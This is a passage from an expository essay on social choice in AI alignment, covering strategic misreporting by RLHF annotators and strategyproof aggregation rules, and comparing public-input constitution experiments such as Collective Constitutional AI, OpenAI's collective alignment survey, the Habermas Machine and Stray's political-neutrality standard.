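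To get better results, their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much weight each annotator gives each feature by finding the weights that best explain her answers (the maximum likelihood estimates, or MLEs), then takes the median weight for each feature. Because these estimates are uncertain, the method trains the model to do well under the least favourable weights within the margin of error.

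Suppose three annotators give warmth weights of −1, 0.2 and 0.5. The median is 0.2 and the average is −0.1. If the annotator with 0.5 acts as if her weight were 50, the median stays at 0.2, but the average jumps to 16.4. However, the median ignores how strongly the first annotator dislikes warmth. The average of the honest weights is negative, so less warmth would increase total utility, but using the positive median would lead to more warmth.

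Leaving out logarithmic factors, the most an annotator can gain by lying is proportional to

κ × √(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes. The factor κ is larger when those comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the model could behave. Halving the possible gain therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The shortfall in average utility has a bound with two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k × √(d/n). Adding annotators reduces one part but increases the other, so a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part constant.

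The part that shrinks as more annotators join does so only if the median approaches the average, which happens when opinions are balanced around the average. If a large population were split equally among the three weights above, the median would stay at 0.2 and the average at −0.1, however many people the developer asked.

The method also assumes that a developer can adjust each feature independently. Real features often conflict; for example, no answer can be both very short and exhaustive. When features conflict, a person can again get more of one by pretending to dislike another.

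The median's protection also depends on what annotators want. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) considers annotators who want the system to select their own rating. Under a plain median, they report whatever they expect the middle rating to be, so their answers converge and stop reflecting their views.

### Copying an annotator at random

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask which ways of combining preferences are strategyproof, leaving aside how to estimate those preferences. They show that a method is strategyproof exactly when each person in effect gets her favourite item from a menu that her own answers cannot change.

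One family of such methods holds a separate vote on each question. People say only which of two options they prefer, so they cannot exaggerate how strongly they feel. An extra vote for an option must never make it less likely to win, and an option that everyone prefers must always win. The main example is *random dictatorship*, which picks an annotator at random and copies her choice.

In the clinic, random dictatorship gives each policy a one-third chance, and group 3's expected utility is 4.33. If group 3 falsely named x as its favourite, x would have a two-thirds chance and y one third, and group 3's expected utility would fall to 4. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, instead of storing a separate model for each annotator, a developer can use a single model whose answers vary at random. It can give everyone the same expected utility as random dictatorship, or come as close to it as the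 developer likes.

This method lowers total utility. The paper calculates how much of the best achievable gain over random answers is lost on four sets of real choices.

| Choices | Loss from random dictatorship | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

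The loss was smaller where people agreed more, but in theory it has no upper limit. The worst cases occur when a few people feel very strongly and a large majority leans slightly the other way.

Random dictatorship may not be the only option. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if people can have any preferences, it is the only strategyproof method that always follows a unanimous first choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that utility is a weighted sum of features. This restriction on preferences allows other methods, including many kinds of question-by-question vote, though nobody has a complete list of them.

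Standard RLHF is close to random dictatorship, but it lets annotators exaggerate the strength of their preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who slightly prefers A to B sometimes picks B. If she picks A every time, the trained model will favour A more. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that acting as if her preferences were stronger always helps her. She might not consider this dishonest, since she is only marking the response she prefers.

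If everyone answered this decisively, RLHF would become strategyproof, but the answers would no longer show how strongly anyone feels. This result applies to a model that chooses between two options at a time, with probabilities that follow the votes. When training pushes a model towards the highest-scoring response on a longer list, people can still benefit from lies like group 3's under Borda.

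### How people answer when they know a system is learning

Experiments show that people change their behaviour when they know an algorithm will learn from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), 750 people used a music player. Those told that the algorithm gave most weight to likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it mainly tracked listening time. Nearly half of the participants said they also behaved strategically on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked so that the platform wouldn't recommend too many similar ones. Observing people's behaviour instead of asking for their preferences therefore doesn't guarantee honest data.

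People may also change their answers for unselfish reasons. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told some players that their decisions would train an AI to make such offers. Across five experiments, these players tried to teach the AI to be fair, whether or not they could benefit later, and many continued to play this way after the training ended.

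According to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of only $1 to $6, and players insisted on fairness even when it cost them money. In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) found that players rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned more both immediately and later, and concluded that the players relied more on intuition than on calculation.

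In Sen's terms, these players expressed a judgment about how the AI should behave, not their own interests. A developer would be wrong to treat their choices as evidence of what they would accept for themselves, even though nobody was trying to cheat. The experiments studied individuals, so they don't show how much an organised group could change a chatbot.

### Changing the views and the voters

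A strategyproof rule removes only the incentive to misreport preferences. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that people can still manipulate the result by changing who counts, what those people value, and how designers measure and combine their values.

Designers are in the best position to manipulate the result. Several rules are ethically defensible, so a designer can work out which one gives the outcome he wants and then defend it on principle. A clinic manager who wants home visits can argue for maximin, and one who wants the shortest average wait can argue for the sum.

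Other people can bias the result after the designers have fixed the rules. Suppose the clinic offers only evening appointments for a year, and most of group 3 registers elsewhere. The next survey of patients would show little demand for home visits, even if everybody answered honestly. Baum gives much graver examples. He argues that the genocide of Indigenous peoples still biases any survey of humanity, because Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations. He also imagines a country that builds a powerful AI system to follow the values of everyone alive. A rival could then kill that country's population so that the system follows the rival's values.

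Some attempts to change the result are good. Campaigners for women's suffrage changed who counted, and teachers of ethics change what people value. Telling good influence from bad therefore requires a standard other than the aggregate, which the influence has already changed. For example, once group 3 has left, the remaining patients may well approve of the timetable that drove it away.

Baum considers three possible standards. Laws that people made collectively can forbid some manipulations, but not every country has such laws. Principles about who should count are also insufficient, since a rule that counts all living adults doesn't rule out killing people to remove them from the count. The third is an ethical theory that doesn't depend on what the population values. Baum suggests, for example, that a system could mainly maximise well-being and follow people's values wherever this reduces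 well-being only slightly. But designers would have to choose the theory, and he accepts that they could manipulate that choice too.

Sen's framework already includes some independent checks. Death rates and untreated illness can reveal harm that a survey misses, and rights can rule out some ways of changing the population. Standard RLHF already combines annotators' preferences, and whoever hires the annotators decides whose preferences are included. Baum therefore seems too relaxed in having seen little need for immediate action in 2024 because AI systems based on social choice were mainly research projects.

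### Comparing the defences

Economists' usual remedy for dishonest reports is to charge people for the effect of their answers on others. When group 3 reports 20 for z, the other two groups' combined utility falls from 21 to 7, so group 3 would owe the monetary equivalent of 14 points for a gain of 1. This removes the incentive to lie, but it requires a price for each point of utility, and the charge would be much harder on poor patients. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes payments that encourage honest answers to subjective questions when nobody can check them. Such payments may make careless annotators more honest, but a small payment is unlikely to sway someone who badly wants a particular result. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

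Limits on influence, such as the median, work well against one dishonest person but less well against a group, because a majority of annotators can set the median together. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe another limit, a cap on how far a system may reduce everyone else's total utility to accommodate one person. The cap applies equally to liars and to people with unusual but honest preferences, so a strict cap could leave those honest people below the minimum utility that a developer wanted to guarantee them.

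Random sampling makes it harder for an organised group to flood a survey. Suppose 300 of the clinic's 6,000 patients campaign for home visits. If an open survey attracts only 300 other replies, the campaigners make up half the respondents. A random sample of 600 would include about 30 of them, or 5 per cent. But sampled patients can still lie, and each has ten times as much influence as in a survey that everyone answers.

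A developer can also test a rule by searching for lies that would benefit the people telling them. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that this test can give false reassurance. In auctions designed by neural networks, a weak search misses profitable lies, so a rule can look strategyproof in training but fail when a bidder searches harder.

Another advantage of measuring capabilities is that observed facts are usually harder to fake than reports. Patients may still change their behaviour if they know it counts, but missing treatment to appear needy hurts them much more than writing down a larger number. Collecting facts about everyone is expensive, so the clinic could check only the claims that would change its decision. Under the sum, z beats x only if home visits are worth more than 19 to group 3, and visiting a few of its members might be enough to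 tell whether 6 or 20 is closer to the truth.

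## Turning public views into written principles for a model

The clinic and the chatbot developer have so far combined people's preferences between particular options. They could instead ask people to judge general principles, such as "put urgent cases first", and train a system on the principles people accept. Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, makes this possible for language models.

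Conitzer and colleagues describe a method in which a model answers a prompt, then revises its answer to fit a principle from a written list, the *constitution*. After several rounds, the final revision becomes a training example. Another model then compares pairs of responses and estimates which better fits some of the principles. These estimates replace annotators' judgments in fitting the reward model. Training still raises a single score, but people now have to settle their disagreements when they write the principles, or a model will settle them when it applies the principles.

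### A panel that contradicts itself

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a certain lock without a key. Three reviewers agree that it should answer if and only if the user has a lawful purpose and the information is freely available, but they disagree about whether these conditions are met.

| | Lawful purpose? | Freely available? | Answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
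| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. *Judgment aggregation* is the study of how to combine yes-or-no judgments on connected questions.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of individual judgments, count everyone equally, and apply the same test to every proposition, looking only at the votes on that proposition. No such rule always gives complete and consistent collective judgments on questions connected like these.

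The three reviewers' votes show why. "The purpose is lawful", "the information is freely available" and "the chatbot should not answer" each have two votes, so the rule must treat them alike. If two votes are enough, the panel accepts all three statements, which cannot all be true. If two votes are not enough, the panel rejects all three and so holds that the purpose is unlawful, that the information is not freely available, and that the chatbot should answer. Larger odd-numbered panels can split in a similar way. On an even-numbered panel, a tied vote gives "lawful" and "not lawful" equal support, so the rule must accept both or neither.

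One way to avoid this inconsistency is to accept a statement only if more than two thirds of the panel support it. If three jointly inconsistent statements each had that much support, at least one reviewer would have to accept all three, which no consistent reviewer can do. But in this example the panel would reach no judgment at all, much as partial comparability left some policies unranked.

A panel can vote on the conditions for answering and let the result decide what the chatbot does, or vote directly on whether the chatbot should answer. If the panel votes on the conditions, the chatbot answers even though two of the three reviewers think it shouldn't. If the panel votes directly, the chatbot refuses, but the panel can't give a consistent reason for the refusal.

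If the conditions are matters of fact, we can also compare how often each method is right. In the table, we assume that each reviewer judges each condition correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of everything else.

| What is true | Correct when voting on conditions | Correct when voting on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| One condition holds | 83.1% | 88.6% |
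| Neither condition holds | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Voting on the conditions is much better at identifying requests the chatbot should answer, but slightly worse at identifying those it should refuse. It also gives people a reason to lie. Reviewer 2, who wants a refusal, can get one by saying the purpose is unlawful.

Standard RLHF is like a vote on the answer, because annotators compare finished responses, while training on a constitution is like a vote on the conditions an answer should meet. A constitution gives reasons that outsiders can read and a model can apply to new requests. However, even if most people accept each principle, most may dislike the answers that the principles produce together.

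### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had problems with its data.

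Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that a constitution couldn't meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275.

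To choose between these, the researchers used a score called *group-aware consensus*. Polis sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score is the share of the larger group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the smaller group that does. This is the Nash product, with approval in place of utility. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.57. If 80 per cent of each group agree, it scores 0.64, although fewer people agree overall.

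Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which requires 85 per cent approval if both groups agree equally, though nobody chose that level of support directly. To avoid the near-duplicate problem, they also merged similar statements so that repetition wouldn't give an idea more weight, whereas Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times.

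They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the standard model scored 22 points higher on the Elo scale, which means that it would win about 53 per cent of comparisons. (A table in the paper labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the finding, but either way the gap is small.)

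Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures whether the model follows the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle in its constitution. The best evidence is a few examples. In one, the models were asked whether the moon landing was faked. The standard model refused to answer, while the public model explained why scientists think the landing was real, which fits the public's emphasis on objectivity.

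The discursive dilemma applies here because each statement was accepted or rejected separately. A statement at the cut-off could have as little as 72.3 per cent support in one group. If two statements each had that much support, as few as 44.6 per cent of the group might accept both, and with four, it's possible that nobody would accept them all. People who want a chatbot to be both "most friendly" and "as unbiased and objective as possible" haven't said what it should tell a user who has written a bad poem. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model and think that settling them will need much more human input.

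The exercise had a small effect on a released product. In its documentation for the Claude 3 models (2024), Anthropic credits this research for a new principle on respecting disability rights. Anthropic chose that principle itself and was not obliged to adopt the rest.

### From rankings to rules at OpenAI

OpenAI worked in the opposite direction, from particular cases to general rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained the rankings. OpenAI then compared these rankings with its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

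OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank responses according to the Spec, since a rulebook can't rank them by itself. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and less often on political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories. The figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, some of the agreement may come from GPT-5's training on human preferences and not from the text of the Spec.

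Researchers and models then proposed changes to the Spec to make it fit the rankings better. This step requires guesswork, because many rules can explain the same choices. In one conversation, a researcher realised that participants would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the proposed rules expressed what they meant.

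OpenAI's staff decided which proposals to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), they clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience. They rejected a popular request for political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of mass targeting. They postponed another popular request, to allow erotica for consenting adults.

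Participants in the same survey also said what a good response to each prompt should do. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the answers into about 15,000 criteria, which people had rated from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They published the full set and a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen by average rating. Averaging treats one person's 7 as equal to another's, and under Sen's framework designers should defend that comparison.

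The shorter version also leaves out criteria that lack consensus. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set includes one criterion that the model should give relevant Islamic context and another that it should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it. The shorter version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

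It is hard to guarantee that criteria are compatible, even when there are only four. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the short version, the model must avoid expressing personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Each criterion is understandable, but a model can hardly meet the second without expressing a moral opinion.

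In a follow-up study, both versions predicted which of two responses a person would prefer a little over 60 per cent of the time. They ordered about three quarters of the pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking. The short version did as well as the full one, but a test against average opinion is unlikely to detect what a small minority lost from the shortening.

### Drafting statements with a language model

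Polis can only select statements that somebody has already written. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (*Science*, 2024) tested a Google DeepMind system that writes new ones. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winning draft. The members then criticised that draft, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

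The experiments' 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of comparisons, and group members often held more similar views afterwards. An analysis of the texts found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The researchers chose the questions, the participants judged the drafts, and nobody trained a chatbot on the results. If someone uses the system to write binding rules, the predicted rankings are a weak point, because a member whose views the model predicts badly has less influence on the first draft and may not know it.

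In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) look for several statements that together represent everyone, instead of one that everybody can accept. With n people and k statements, each statement has to represent n/k people. By their standard, the choice of statements is fair if no group of that size would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and their assigned statements below it. They prove that a simple procedure achieves this if a language model can reliably write widely supported statements and predict how people will rate them.

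Suppose 95 per cent of group 2 at the clinic and 40 per cent of each of the other two groups agree that the system should keep evening appointments for people who work during the day. The group-aware consensus score is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.15, far below the cut-off in the American experiment. If there are three statements to choose, however, group 2 is large enough to claim one because it makes up a third of the patients.

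Fish and colleagues tried the method on opinions about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Of 100 participants, 93 felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by five statements. Such a list works well for showing a developer what people think, but less well as a constitution, because the statements may contradict each other and somebody still has to choose between them.

### Sen on public reasoning

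Sen gives discussion a larger role than these voting rules do. In *The Idea of Justice*, he treats democracy as government by discussion, in which people give reasons, hear objections and sometimes change their minds. An aggregation rule that takes preferences as fixed leaves out this process.

Discussion can also bring in facts. If reviewer 1 shows reviewer 2 that any public library has a book on opening locks, reviewer 2 will accept both conditions and vote to answer. The majority then accepts the conditions and the conclusion, so the contradiction disappears. This won't always happen, since people who know the same facts can still disagree about what matters.

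Sen also wants the discussion to include outsiders. Following Adam Smith, he argues that people from elsewhere can expose prejudices that everyone in a community shares. They can do this by contributing arguments, without having a vote in the decision. For example, a panel of Americans could benefit from hearing what people in Senegal think of a rule about religious questions, even if the model served only Americans.

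Sen also argues that people can judge what is more or less just without agreeing on a perfectly just society, just as they can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. In his best-known example, three children claim a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is poor and has no other toys, and Carla made it. Reasonable people may never agree on who should have it, but all three claims are reasons not to lock it in a cupboard.

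This gives AI developers a reason to look for agreement on particular improvements before trying to write a complete constitution. Reviewers with different ideals may all agree that one response is worse than another. OpenAI's participants made comparisons like this, but separately and without weighing wider effects such as mass political persuasion. The Americans on Polis saw each other's statements but mostly just voted on them. The Habermas Machine comes closer to discussion, although its participants exchanged views through a model. Their views converged, but this doesn't show that they had heard better arguments, since people also move towards a group to avoid conflict.

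### Equal approval from opposing sides

On many political questions, discussion will not produce agreement, but a chatbot still has to answer. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called *maximum equal approval*. Researchers would ask people on each side of a controversy whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The best answer has the same approval rate on every side, and that rate is as high as possible.

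Stray rejects a simpler definition, that a neutral chatbot has no effect on people's opinions. A model trained to have no effect would learn to stop people from changing their minds, if necessary by hiding good arguments from them, and Sen would object to the definition for the same reason. The worry behind it is still real. Stray cites an experiment in which conversations with several models moved voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points.

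The details of the standard matter, as three possible answers show.

| Answer | Approval on side 1 | Approval on side 2 | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 55% | **75%** | **0.52** | 55% |
| Q | 68% | 64% | 66% | 0.44 | **64%** |
| R | 62% | 62% | 62% | 0.38 | 62% |

With sides of equal size, P has the most supporters, and it also wins under group-aware consensus. If approval must be exactly equal, only R qualifies, even though both sides approve of Q more. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. Under that reading, which is maximin applied to approval, Q wins. This standard is easier to defend because it doesn't lower approval on both sides for the sake of equality.

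Equal approval protects a minority that would be outvoted under a consensus filter, but only if the designers recognise that minority as a side. Deciding who counts as a side gives them a lot of power. If people who think the moon landing was faked count as a side, they could lower the score of every accurate answer about it. The standard therefore suits disputes about values much better than disputes about facts, and it needs a separate accuracy requirement.

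### Who has the last word

Participants had real influence in all these exercises, but none of them could require a company to change a model.

| Exercise | Who chose the participants | Who supplied what they judged | Who could override the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers, through a survey company | Mostly participants, after moderation | The researchers and Anthropic |
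| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Habermas Machine | Researchers | A language model, from participants' opinions | Nobody was bound by it |
| Generative social choice | Researchers | A language model, from participants' opinions | Nobody was bound by it |

The companies kept this control in 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change, staff from several departments approve the final version, and public feedback is one source of ideas. In October OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company writes the document and limits how far developers and users can direct its models.

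Anthropic's new constitution, published in January as *Claude's Constitution* (2026), generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. This may help the model in situations that no rule covers, but it makes public input harder to trace, because a vote on a short principle has less effect when the model weighs many considerations together. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company also asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many said they wanted more time for life outside work. Asking people about their hopes is useful, but it doesn't let them choose the model's principles.

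*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that Anthropic puts itself at the top of the hierarchy Claude follows, and that Claude's constitution is so thorough that it appears to settle questions the public should still be debating. The first point is accurate. The second is less convincing, since critics can argue with a published text much more easily than with the hidden trade-offs in a reward model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar case for constitutions over RLHF, but warns that in Collective Constitutional AI the majority's principles govern everyone, including those who disagreed.

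A more serious worry is that consultation makes a company's decisions look democratic without giving anyone else power over them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds clear evidence that the major companies have explored ways to democratise alignment, but little sign that they have meaningfully adopted them. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that AI governance must be representative, transparent and accountable. Anthropic's experiment was fairly representative and transparent, with a representative sample and published data, but it did badly on accountability because participants had no remedy if the company ignored them.

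Some proposals would move the decision outside AI companies. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that publicly mandated models follow a constitution that citizens help to draft, test and revise repeatedly. A public mandate would give the text more authority than a company can, though a government could also ignore the results or write the questions to suit itself.

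Companies have some good reasons not to promise to follow survey results. OpenAI's participants, for example, judged single responses and didn't consider what could happen if millions of voters received tailored political messages. But that is also a reason to give them the missing information and ask again, and to let someone outside the company write the question.
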